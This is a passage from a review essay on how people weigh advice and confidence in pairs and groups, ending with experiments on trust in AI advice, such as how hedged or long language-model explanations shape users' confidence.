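Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic by giving one member of each pair better evidence than the other. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a culprit among nine photographs. Each student saw a computer-made portrait of the culprit, like those British police build from witness descriptions, but could not see their partner's. One portrait closely resembled the culprit and the other resembled nobody in particular. The partners talked for up to two minutes and then chose separately.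 Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed. The better portrait switched between partners from trial to trial, so a persuasive personality could not explain the result.

The second and third experiments, with 82 and 78 participants, used simple shapes instead of faces. Each person judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target, and the informed partner's target made the answer fairly obvious.

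| Task | Both chose the answer the strong evidence pointed to | Both chose another answer | Pair disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Shapes | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Shapes, face to face or by instant message | 85% | 10% | 6% |

Two people can agree on the right answer without either persuading the other, so these figures need a baseline. In pilot studies, people working alone chose the culprit 73% of the time with the good portrait and 7% with the poor one. If they had chosen separately, both would have been right on about 5% of trials. The same calculation gives 48% for the shapes. If always following the informed partner is the maximum, the pairs achieved about 82% of the possible improvement over the baseline with faces and 89% with shapes. The heuristic therefore worked about equally well in both tasks, and the pairs' lower success rate with faces mostly reflects how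 hard the faces were even for informed partners.

The experiments do not completely isolate the effect of confidence. Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence people had, and informed partners reported more confidence, but they could also give reasons, and those reasons may have persuaded the other person. In the face task, the pairs spent much of their time discussing ears and hair. People also had little to lose by yielding, because agreeing on a wrong answer still paid 20p.

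Who suggested an answer first may also have mattered. In the third experiment, informed partners did so on 73% of trials. People who more often suggested an answer first also prevailed more often, and this held equally for weak and strong evidence. Speaking first without suggesting an answer was not linked to prevailing. When their evidence was weak, participants who rated themselves as dominant prevailed more often than less dominant participants. Pairs who typed to each other did as well as pairs who met face to face, although the researchers had expected tone of voice and facial expressions to help.

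### When both people say how sure they are

*Own and others' confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026) reports two experiments on how people use advice given both their own confidence and the other person's. In one, 203 people in the United States saw a picture of 50 to 100 animals for six seconds, estimated the number and rated their confidence. They then saw an earlier participant's estimate and confidence rating, and could revise their own estimate. In the other, run in the week before the 2020 presidential election, 213 people did the same with predictions of how each of 20 states would vote.

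The average weight of advice was 0.37 for the animals and 0.30 for the election. Confident peers had more influence than unsure ones, mainly on deciders who were unsure. For the animals, a peer's high confidence raised the weight by 0.12 if the decider was unsure and by 0.05 if the decider was sure. For the election, the increases were 0.08 and 0.05. Weights were highest when an unsure decider got advice from a confident peer, at 0.50 for the animals and 0.37 for the election.

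Gradassi and colleagues conclude that some discounting may come from knowing too little about the source. But an average of 0.50, or halfway toward the peer's answer, still seems low when the participant is unsure and the peer is confident. If both people's confidence is informative, the participant should treat the peer's answer as more precise than her own and move more than halfway. Participants may have doubted that their peers used the confidence scale as they did, and they received no feedback that could settle this.

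In the animal task, deciders gave extra weight to confident peers, but the quality of the advice hardly justified it. The researchers picked peer estimates about 20% away from the decider's own, in the direction of the truth, whether or not the peer was confident. Deciders would have done better by moving further toward the estimates of both kinds of peer.

The averages also combine different strategies. Deciders compromised in 72% of animal rounds and 60% of election rounds, and kept their first estimate in 19% and 30%. They copied the peer in fewer than one round in ten, and a small subgroup did most of the copying. Deciders compromised and copied more often when they were unsure and the peer was confident. These results exclude the 8% of animal rounds and 16% of election rounds in which people moved away from the advice or overshot it.

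### What overconfident advisers lose when people find out

*Trust is a two way street* cites research in which people followed confident advisers even though confidence had little or no relation to accuracy, and even when advisers exaggerated their confidence to gain influence. Whether such advisers lose credibility for their errors depends on how easily others can check the advice and whether it included specific claims.

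In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' body weight from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser was either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs, and was on average either 95% or 30% confident. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs.

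On a five-point credibility scale, participants rated inaccurate advisers 2.2 if they had been confident and 2.8 if they had been unsure. They rated accurate advisers 4.0 and 3.7 respectively. Participants therefore penalized confident errors more than hesitant ones, as they should if they care about calibration. But the weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly between confident and unsure advisers. It was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones. The 0.54 is high for inaccurate advisers, perhaps because participants believed the adviser had a better view. The measure also ignored direction, so moving away from the advice counted as following it.

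In a second study with 377 people, Sah and colleagues gave some participants free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, gave others none, and let the rest buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. Without feedback, participants gave confident advisers' advice a weight of 0.93 and unsure advisers' advice a weight of 0.60, and the advisers' accuracy made no difference.

When feedback cost a ticket, 56% of participants never bought any. Over the five photographs, people with an unsure adviser bought feedback 1.6 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for people with a confident one. An adviser's confidence therefore also discouraged people from checking whether it was justified. People who never bought feedback gave confident advisers twice the weight they gave unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42), while among buyers the adviser's confidence made no difference. Buyers may have been more sceptical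 to begin with, so the feedback may not fully explain this difference.

In three studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), overconfident people did not lose status in their groups even after others received clear information about their actual performance. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, noted that these people had shown their confidence mostly through posture and tone of voice, whereas in studies that found a penalty for overconfidence, it was expressed in explicit statements.

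Tenney and colleagues asked 444 people to choose between a confident partner and a cautious one for a paid task that involved reading emotions from faces. Some participants read the candidates' statements about how well they had done in a practice round. Others watched videos in which the confident candidate sprawled across neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched and spoke softly. At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident candidate.

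Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident candidate fell to 40% among those who had read the statements but was still 67% among those who had watched the videos. In a repeat with 201 people, who learned that both candidates had scored 2 out of 10, the figures were 36% and 66% respectively.

Tenney and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. Someone who says he did better than most people can be proved wrong by his score, but someone who only speaks loudly and looks relaxed hasn't claimed any particular score. Their later experiments support this explanation, because confident body language did become a liability when it clearly accompanied a claim that could turn out false. In the videos of the first experiment, the candidates talked about things like where they came from, not about the practice round. The relaxed candidate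 had said nothing untrue, so participants had little reason to punish him, though they had no good reason to prefer him either, since his score was just as bad. This may also explain why Sah and colleagues found a penalty, since their advisers attached a percentage to a ten-pound range, which is easy to check.

### Judging advisers without feedback

People often never learn the right answer, or learn it too late to be useful. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that in these cases people judge an adviser by how often she agrees with them, and give more weight to agreement or disagreement when they are sure of their own answer.

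Suppose a decider is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions. An independent adviser who is right 60% of the time agrees with her on 54%. If she judges the advisers' accuracy by how often they agree with her, she ranks them correctly but underestimates both, and sees a gap of 8 percentage points between them instead of 20.

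She learns most about her advisers from how often they agree with her on questions where she is already confident. If her confidence matches her accuracy, and each adviser is as accurate on hard questions as on easy ones, then when she is 95% sure, the better adviser agrees with her 77% of the time and the worse one 59%. When she is only 55% sure, the figures are 53% and 51%, so she learns almost nothing from their agreement about which adviser is better.

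Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. Four virtual advisers took turns. Two were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. One adviser in each pair was well calibrated and was always right when saying "I'm sure". Half the participants heard a tone after each wrong final answer, and the other half got no feedback on individual trials.

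Overall, participants rated the accurate advisers as more competent than the inaccurate ones, and the calibrated advisers as more competent than the uncalibrated ones. Ratings from the 23 people without feedback followed the same pattern but are weak evidence on their own (p = 0.07 for accuracy and 0.05 for calibration).

Sah and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones without feedback. They saw only five photographs, whereas each dot-counting participant had 100 rounds with each adviser. Even after 100 rounds, a participant who simply counted how often each adviser agreed with them would rank the 80% accurate adviser above the 60% accurate one only about 86% of the time. People guessing body weight from a face may also have had few confident answers to check an adviser against.

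Judging advisers by how often they agree with the decider goes wrong when an adviser shares her errors. Someone who is right only 70% of the time, but makes exactly the same mistakes as she does, agrees with her on every question. She would rate him above an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time, although he never tells her anything she did not already think. Giving more weight to the answers she is sure of does not solve this. When she is sure and wrong, he agrees with her and the better adviser usually contradicts her, so she marks down the better adviser most heavily for the corrections she most needs.

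Pescetelli and Yeung tested this in two further experiments in which the advice depended on the participant's first answer. Without feedback, participants' trust in advisers shifted in the directions the theory predicts, and the pattern differed from the one with feedback. In their computer simulations of larger groups, the same way of judging advisers could produce lasting clusters of people with similar biases. Since colleagues often share errors, a team that never checks its answers may come to trust the members who contribute least.

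### Strangers, estimates and silence

Advisers in these experiments are usually strangers, and deciders seldom see them. Adviser and decider communicated through a computer in 111 of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues pooled, and they met face to face in only two. Few of the studies measured whether deciders liked their advisers or saw them as similar to themselves, although both probably affect whom people listen to at work.

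In the standard procedure, deciders also cannot ask advisers for their reasons, so discounting may be weaker in teams that talk. Pulford and colleagues' pairs could talk, and the uninformed partners usually gave way, but those pairs also earned nothing if they disagreed. Pulford and colleagues also cite research in which people who formed their own estimate first moved toward the advice, while people who heard the advice first tended to move away from it. Experimenters nearly always ask for the decider's own estimate first, whereas in teams, colleagues often speak before the decider has made up her mind.

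The pooled studies also cover only numerical estimates, where people can settle on a figure between their own and the adviser's. Bailey and colleagues excluded choices between distinct options, so the average weight of 39% is not a measure of how often people would give up their own diagnosis for someone else's.

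## Experiments on human groups that decide together

When people decide together, each person both advises and decides, and they can usually talk. Experiments show that two people of similar skill can do better together than either would alone. When their skills differ, they tend to treat each other as equals, which wastes much of the better person's advantage. Larger groups working on problems they can reason about often give more weight to the member who would score highest alone, but they also give weight to whoever acts most competent.

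### Two people and a faint image

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two displays in quick succession, each for 85 milliseconds. Both displays contained a ring of six striped patches, and in one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer, and then both learned which display was correct. The researchers compared the pair's sensitivity to small contrast differences with that of its better member.

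| Experiment | Pairs | Conditions | Pair compared with its better member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Partners had fairly similar sensitivity | Better |
| 2 | 11 | Researchers secretly added noise to the images of one partner, both or neither | Better with equal images, no reliable gain with unequal ones |
| 3 | 14 | Partners saw each other's choices but could not talk | No gain |
| 4 | 11 | Partners could talk but never learned the right answers | Better |

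The third and fourth experiments suggest that pairs gained by telling each other how sure they were on each trial. Partners who could talk did not need to know how often the other had been right, and knowing this was not enough if they could not share how sure they were.

In the second experiment, pairs gained more from deciding together when their members were similarly sensitive. On the line that Bahrami and colleagues fitted to the results, two equally sensitive partners were together 1.34 times as sensitive as either alone. When one partner was half as sensitive as the other, the pair was 1.04 times as sensitive as its better member. When one was a fifth as sensitive, the pair was 0.86 times as sensitive as its better member, who would have done better alone. On the fitted line, a pair only matches its better member when the weaker one is 0.43 times as sensitive, close to the 0.41 that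 the confidence-sharing formula predicts.

However, the noise switched between the partners at random from trial to trial, and neither of them knew about it. Neither partner was consistently worse, so the pair had no lasting difference in skill to discover. The experiment shows that partners could not fully tell from each other's confidence who had the poorer view on a given trial, but it leaves open whether people can learn over time who is better.

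Other researchers have found similar gains. Hsieh, Fifić and Yang (2020), in *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, used the same kind of task and another in which people reported whether a faint pattern was present. Partners exchanged confidence without speaking, and pairs again beat their better member mainly when the two were similarly sensitive. In *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, 18 younger pairs were on average 1.13 times as sensitive as their better member, and 16 older pairs were 1.25 times as sensitive. Given how similar the partners were, the confidence-sharing formula predicts about 1.20 and 1.24. Participants chose their own answer over their partner's slightly less than half the time, so they showed no sign of the egocentric discounting common in advice experiments.

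### Equality bias

In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (2015), Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues tested what happens when one partner is consistently better. Equality bias is the tendency of group members to weigh each other's opinions as if everyone were equally competent. *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making* (2015), the doctoral thesis of Bang, one of the researchers, describes four experiments with 98 pairs of male students in Denmark, Iran, China and Britain. The task was again to find the odd patch, but partners could not talk. Each chose a display and rated his confidence from 1 to 5. When they disagreed, the computer randomly picked one partner, who saw both answers and both ratings and then decided for the pair. Both partners then learned the right answer. Most pairs completed 256 trials.

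*Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports that when partners disagreed, the better member was right about 70% of the time, yet adopted the weaker member's answer more than 40% of the time. The weaker member, who was right about 30% of the time, adopted the better member's answer in only about half of cases. Each was equally likely to decide for the pair, so the better member's answer prevailed in about 55% of disagreements.

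According to Medical Xpress, the better member should have yielded in 30% of disagreements. That rate would be ideal if he knew when his partner was right. If he had no idea, he should never yield, because he would be right 70% of the time by keeping his own answer, 58% by yielding on a random 30% of disagreements, and 54% by yielding on a random 40%. The best rate therefore depends on how well the confidence ratings indicate who is right.

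Bang uses a measure that takes confidence ratings into account. A computer model estimates from past feedback how likely each member is to be right and multiplies that probability by his stated confidence. It then multiplies the partner's result by *γ* (gamma), which represents how much the partner influences the decider beyond what his record implies. The model picks the answer with the higher score. Suppose the decider has been right 70% of the time and has confidence 3, while his partner has been right 60% of the time and has confidence 4. The decider's answer scores 2.1 and his partner's scores 2.4 × *γ*, so he should switch if *γ* is 1 but keep his own answer if it is 0.8. For each participant, the researchers compared the *γ* that best fitted his choices with the *γ* that would have made the joint decisions most accurate. Better members gave their partners too much weight, and weaker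 members gave theirs too little.

Three of the experiments tested possible reasons for this:

- Participants might forget who had done better, so 11 Iranian pairs saw a running score of both partners' accuracy after every trial.
- The gap in skill might be too small or too accidental to notice, so the researchers secretly added noise to the weaker partner's images throughout the main session for 23 Danish and Iranian pairs.
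- Participants might not care enough, so 17 British pairs bet between 20p and £1 on each answer, and both partners won or lost money on the joint decision.

The bias appeared in all three experiments. The one with constant noise is especially useful because the added noise created a real gap between the partners. When researchers label partners "better" and "worse" from their results alone, part of the difference is luck, and partners would be right to ignore that part.

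The researchers also found no significant differences between countries, although they had chosen Denmark, China and Iran for their different levels of trust. In a survey that Bang cites, 71% of respondents in Norway and Sweden, 52% in China and 11% in Iran agreed that most people can be trusted. Equality bias is clearly not limited to one culture, but a study of male students aged 18 to 30 doing one visual task is too narrow to support Medical Xpress's conclusion that the bias appears to be a universal human trait.

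The cause of the bias is unclear. Bahador Bahrami, the senior researcher, suggested that people may want to share responsibility for mistakes, that weaker members may want to feel included, and that stronger ones may not want to shut them out. *Shared responsibility in collective decisions* (2019), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarises a related argument that people often decide in groups to protect themselves from regret, punishment and stress if things go badly. People also misjudge their own ability. Bang cites research in which both weak and strong performers thought they were about as good as everyone else. But ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, since the bias persisted when a running score was on the screen. Egocentric discounting explains only the weaker members' behaviour, because the stronger ones gave their partners too much weight.

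A running score may also make the gap look smaller than it is. If two people are right on 80% and 63% of trials and their errors are independent, the better one is right on 70% of their disagreements. Someone who weighted the partners in proportion to their scores would give the better one only 56% of the weight, which is about how often the pairs followed the better partner. If participants reasoned this way, they made a mistake about probability, which can be explained without a social motive.

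### Confidence matching

Partners also tend to adjust their expressed confidence to similar levels, which is called confidence matching. In an experiment by Bang and others, partners saw each other's answers and confidence ratings, and the computer adopted the more confident answer. Their ratings became more similar than those of people working alone. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) explain why this can help in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*. Some people habitually sound surer than others, and if a pair always follows the more confident partner, such a person may dominate without being right more often. Matching removes this habitual difference, so a rise in someone's confidence is more likely to mean that she has better evidence this time.

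But matching also hides differences in skill. Suppose one partner is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, their errors are independent, and their confidence never varies. If they honestly say "80% sure" and "60% sure", the pair always follows the better partner and is right 80% of the time. If both say "70% sure", they have to toss a coin whenever they disagree, and their joint accuracy falls to 70%. In practice, confidence varies from trial to trial and still carries some information, so the loss is smaller.

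*Does interaction matter?* tested this trade-off on data from 29 pairs. A computer always chose the more confident answer, first using the original confidence ratings and then using ratings put on a common scale for both partners, an extreme form of matching. Rescaling made the choices slightly more accurate if the weaker partner had more than about 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity, and slightly less accurate below that.

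People talking to each other usually express confidence with phrases like "I'm absolutely sure" or "that was a wild guess" rather than numbers. Riccardo Fusaroli and colleagues studied recorded conversations and found that partners' ways of expressing confidence became more similar over time. Pairs who expressed confidence more similarly gained more from working together.

Blanchard and colleagues studied how matching works when people differ in trait confidence, a stable tendency to feel sure across many kinds of task. They screened 1,189 people and selected 210 Australian students who were clearly high or low in trait confidence, forming 35 pairs of each combination. The pairs met by video call and answered general knowledge questions with two options. Everyone first answered alone. In one condition, they then saw their partner's answer and confidence rating for five seconds and answered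 again separately. In another, they discussed the question and agreed on a joint answer. The table shows the gains over their first answers in percentage points.

| Pair | Accuracy, after seeing partner's answer | Accuracy, after talking | Confidence, after seeing partner's answer | Confidence, after talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low in trait confidence | 8.7 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| One low, one high | 4.6 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
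| Both high | 5.9 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Accuracy barely changed when people answered a second time without any contact. Talking helped more than seeing a number when one or both partners were high in trait confidence, while pairs low in trait confidence gained about equally from both. Perhaps confident people change their minds only when someone makes them explain themselves. Partners' confidence converged quickly in both conditions, but more closely matched confidence predicted larger gains in accuracy only when partners could not talk.

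Trait confidence was a poor guide to who knew the answers. Members of high-confidence pairs averaged 83% confidence in the screening tests, and members of low-confidence pairs averaged 54%. But before any contact, their accuracy on the general knowledge questions differed by less than three percentage points in every condition.

These results are less certain than they look in the table. The researchers cut each test from 22 questions to 10 because of poor reliability, but the accuracy scores were still not very reliable. The discussion condition always came after the condition without talking and used different questions, on which confidence was less closely related to accuracy. This might explain why matching did not predict gains in the discussion condition. The gains were also measured against the partners' own average, so they don't show that pairs beat their better member.

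### When groups recognise their best member

Groups working on richer problems have often made better use of expertise. Philip Yetton and Preston Bottger (1982) gave groups the moon-survival exercise and found that they would do about as well by adopting the ranking of the member they judged best as by having a full discussion. Bryan Bonner, Michael Baumann and Reeshad Dalal (2002) had groups of three play Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden code from feedback on their guesses. The groups gave more weight to their best performer, especially when the researchers had told them who it was, and did about as well as the best of three people working alone.

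This conflicts less with the experiments on pairs than it seems to, because the researchers used different standards. In older research, a group did well if it matched its best member. By that standard, the pairs with unequal images in Bahrami and colleagues' second experiment also did well on average, since their results did not differ reliably from those of their better member. Mahmoodi and colleagues tested whether each person gave his partner's opinion the best possible weight, which is a much stricter standard.

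The tasks also differ in how much members can check each other's claims. If someone proposes a code in Mastermind that contradicts earlier feedback, anyone can point this out. In the moon exercise, a member can at least point out that matches will not burn without oxygen. A person who has glimpsed a faint patch can say little more than that it looked fairly clear. Bahrami and colleagues note that earlier research found that the most competent member tends to dominate when there is clear feedback about the truth.

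Telling a group who its best member is does not seem to be enough to make it rely on that person, unless it can also check their reasoning. The Iranian pairs who saw a running score knew who was ahead but still gave each other's opinions almost equal weight. Bonner's groups could also follow the expert's reasoning, which may be why they made more use of knowing who the expert was.

Discussion probably helps for the same reason. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, argue that discussion lets members hear the evidence behind each opinion and so reassess signs of reliability such as status and confidence. They cite research in which a well-argued opinion persuaded people more than one merely stated with high confidence. Talking may add little when there is little to argue about. In *Does interaction matter?*, the 15 pairs who could discuss the faint images did not differ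 significantly from the 14 who saw only each other's ratings, and neither group improved between the first and second half of the experiment. Still, these pairs more often followed the partner whose confidence better distinguished his right answers from his wrong ones.

All these comparisons are between studies that also differ in group size, task and measure of success. They make it plausible that checkable reasons matter more than knowing who is best, but they don't separate the effects of the two.

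### Acting competent

A checkable answer helps a group only if someone checks it. In *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?* (2009), Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff studied same-sex groups of four. They used a personality questionnaire to measure dominance, the tendency to be assertive and take charge. Dominant members gained more influence, and both their teammates and outsiders who watched recordings considered them more competent.

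Anderson and Kilduff tested whether this impression was accurate by having further groups solve mathematics problems from a business school admission test. Dominant members spoke up more, proposed more answers and tended to be the first to propose one. Their teammates thought they were better at mathematics, but neither their earlier test scores nor their proposed answers showed greater skill. On 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone suggested.

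Dominant members' reputation for mathematical skill did not match their ability, on problems the others could have solved themselves. This is stronger evidence that groups deferred blindly than the 94% figure, which is not enough on its own because many first answers may have been right. Anderson and Kilduff conclude that dominant people gain influence by acting in ways that make them look competent, rather than by bullying others. Their teammates may therefore have been trying to follow the most capable person and picked the wrong one.

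Speaking first can also reflect a low standard of evidence. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, people made perceptual decisions alone and then in pairs, where one partner could see the other's decision before deciding. Those who needed less evidence when deciding alone tended to go first in the pair, and this limited the pair's accuracy. Perceptual ability had no such effect. By contrast, Pulford and colleagues found that the partner with better evidence usually suggested an answer first. Answering early is therefore a useful signal of expertise when people's evidence differs greatly, but a poor one when they differ mainly in how cautious they are.

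### Announcing who knows what

Sometimes no member is the best one to follow, because each knows a different part of the answer. In a hidden profile, members can find the best option only by pooling what each of them alone knows. Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates. Anna has six strengths and Beth has four, all equally important. Everyone knows all four of Beth's strengths, but each person knows only two of Anna's, and no two people know the same ones. Each therefore thinks Beth is ahead four to two, although Anna would win six to four if they pooled what they know.

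In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four to choose a student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the facts that favoured him were divided among the members, fewer than a quarter did.

One reason is that a fact has more chances to come up when more people know it. If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, also proposes that a person working with others automatically takes account of what they know and see, so things that only she knows may seem less important to her. The members in the hiring example also agree about Beth from the start, so they have little reason to keep looking.

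Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum tested a remedy in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion* (1995). Students read about a murder and then met in groups of three to decide which suspect was guilty. Some clues were in all three booklets, and others were in only one. In some groups, the researchers announced at the start which member had extra information about which suspect. These groups discussed more of the unshared clues and were more likely to identify the murderer. Privately telling members, before they read, that they would know more about one suspect did not have the same effect.

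The announcement had to be public, probably because it changes what the listeners do. They know whom to ask about each suspect, and they have a reason to believe a clue that nobody else can confirm. In the chest-pain case, only the nurse has measured the difference between the patient's two arms, so nobody else can confirm it. If the junior doctor knows that the nurse has examined the patient most thoroughly, she is more likely to ask what the nurse found, even if she still trusts the cardiologist more about the heart tracing.

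## Experiments comparing AI advice with human advice

On questions with a right answer, people tend to see an AI system as more confident and competent than a person who behaves the same way, largely because they expect the AI to be more accurate. Long explanations and confident wording raise trust in the AI further, often without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, many experiments on AI advice do not include a human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether a confident colleague would have had the same effect.

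### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

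The findings known as "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" conflict less than their names suggest, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and Logg's had not. Logg and her colleagues also found that professional forecasters gave algorithms' advice less weight than laypeople did. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in 2019 that people trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective.

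More recent work suggests that people decide whether to accept an AI's output mainly by how accurate they believe the AI is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. On each item, participants either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own, and they accepted it more often when they believed the AI was accurate.

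People changed their beliefs about the AI's accuracy only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. If the evidence should have lowered someone's estimate from 80% to 60%, for example, she would have lowered it to about 70%. People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with one 3 to 4 points higher. Good grammar corrections could therefore make people too optimistic about the travel plans.

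This slow updating fits poorly with algorithm aversion, which Biswas and colleagues describe as losing more trust after a few visible errors than Bayes' rule justifies. It is still unclear how quickly people give up on an AI that makes mistakes.

Trust in AI advice also depends on what people think of the human alternative. Landrum et al. (2026) found that people still considered licensed clinicians more credible sources of health advice than generative AI, although they generally considered the AI's advice competent. People who are sceptical of traditional medical authority may rate AI advice more favourably.

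### The same behaviour under different labels

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on whether a label alone changes how people see an adviser. In the first, 113 people watched two agents, one labelled a robot and the other a person, decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers generated both agents' choices and response times from the same earlier participant's results. After each choice, participants rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the robot 54 and the person 46.

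The table shows the five experiments in which people rated the confidence of an AI and a person.

| Experiment | People | Task and agents | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Faint patterns, robot and person with human-like behaviour | 54 | 46 |
| 2 | 109 | Faint patterns, robot and person with fast, regular responses | 64 | 52 |
| 3 | 56 | Faint patterns, "computer algorithm" and person, no pictures of them | 57 | 48 |
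| 4 | 59 | Which of two countries has the larger or smaller population | 63 | 59 |
| 6 | 60 | Which emotion a face shows | 70 | 70 |

In every experiment where the task had a right answer, participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy and more competent than the person. In the first experiment, the gap in perceived confidence narrowed as participants watched more choices. Participants also treated quick responses as a sign of confidence, slightly more so for the robot than for the person. This could mislead users of language models, because a model's speed is a poor sign of its competence.

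The fifth experiment tested whether labeling advice as an algorithm's or a person's changes what people do. Fifty-two people judged the faint patterns themselves, then saw the choice of an algorithm or another person and could change their answer. When the advice contradicted their answer, they switched 30% of the time overall, and significantly more often if the advice came from the algorithm. The two advisers were equally accurate, so participants had no good reason to prefer either.

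In the emotion-recognition task, the AI and the person received nearly the same average ratings, but the ratings depended on which one participants watched first. Those who watched the person first rated the AI 71 and the person 67, while those who watched the AI first rated the AI 69 and the person 73. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people initially expect humans to be better at reading faces but change their minds after seeing human errors. Some participants said afterwards that the other person's choices had surprised them.

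In the seventh experiment, the researchers manipulated beliefs about accuracy. Participants watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then watched both make more choices, now with equal accuracy, and rated the previously better algorithm's confidence at 59 and the other's at 55. This shows that a belief about accuracy is enough to change how confident an adviser seems. But a 25-point difference in past accuracy produced a gap of only 4 points in rated confidence, compared with gaps of 8 to 12 points between AI and person in the first three experiments. Unless participants expected the AI to be much more accurate than the person, something else probably contributed to those larger gaps. Colombatto and Fleming also suspect a more general tendency to see AI as confident.

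The researchers registered the first five experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and the last two in April and September 2024. They described the AI as a robot or an algorithm, not a chatbot. If beliefs about accuracy drive the effect, it may have grown or shrunk as more people have used language models and seen what the models get right and wrong.

### Hedges and long explanations

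Language models usually answer without stating a probability, so users have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people could do this. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice or trivia questions, and the researchers recorded the probability that each model internally gave its answer. Participants read the model's answer and explanation, without seeing this probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

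One way to test such estimates is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and check which has the higher estimate. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the internal probabilities about which answers were right. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

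In further experiments, the researchers had the models start their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the explanations' length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. Some participants saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

Hedges lowered participants' confidence in the answers, and longer explanations raised it. But longer explanations did not help participants judge the answers. Participants rated right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation.

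A hedge is useful only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because most of them knew too little to improve on an answer they doubted. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

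The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People would probably overestimate the models less on an ordinary mix of questions. The models are also several generations old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. But Steyvers and colleagues' explanation for the overestimation could still apply. Developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so training may reward explanations that sound more convincing than they should.

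### How an AI's confidence affects the user's own

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people match an AI's confidence as they do a human partner's, even though the AI does not adjust to theirs. They had 270 people predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone. In the AI stage, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and 80% confident on average, while participants working alone were right 64% of the time.

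Participants' confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's average confidence during the middle stage and stayed closer after the AI was removed. This happened whether the AI advised them, had an equal say or made the decision while they watched. The effect was weaker when participants learned after each question whether they had been right.

The change made most participants' calibration worse. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time but 72% confident is overconfident by 8 points. If her confidence rises to 78% and her accuracy stays the same, she is overconfident by 14 points. Among participants who had the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration also rejected more of its correct advice, perhaps because they had become too sure of their own answers.

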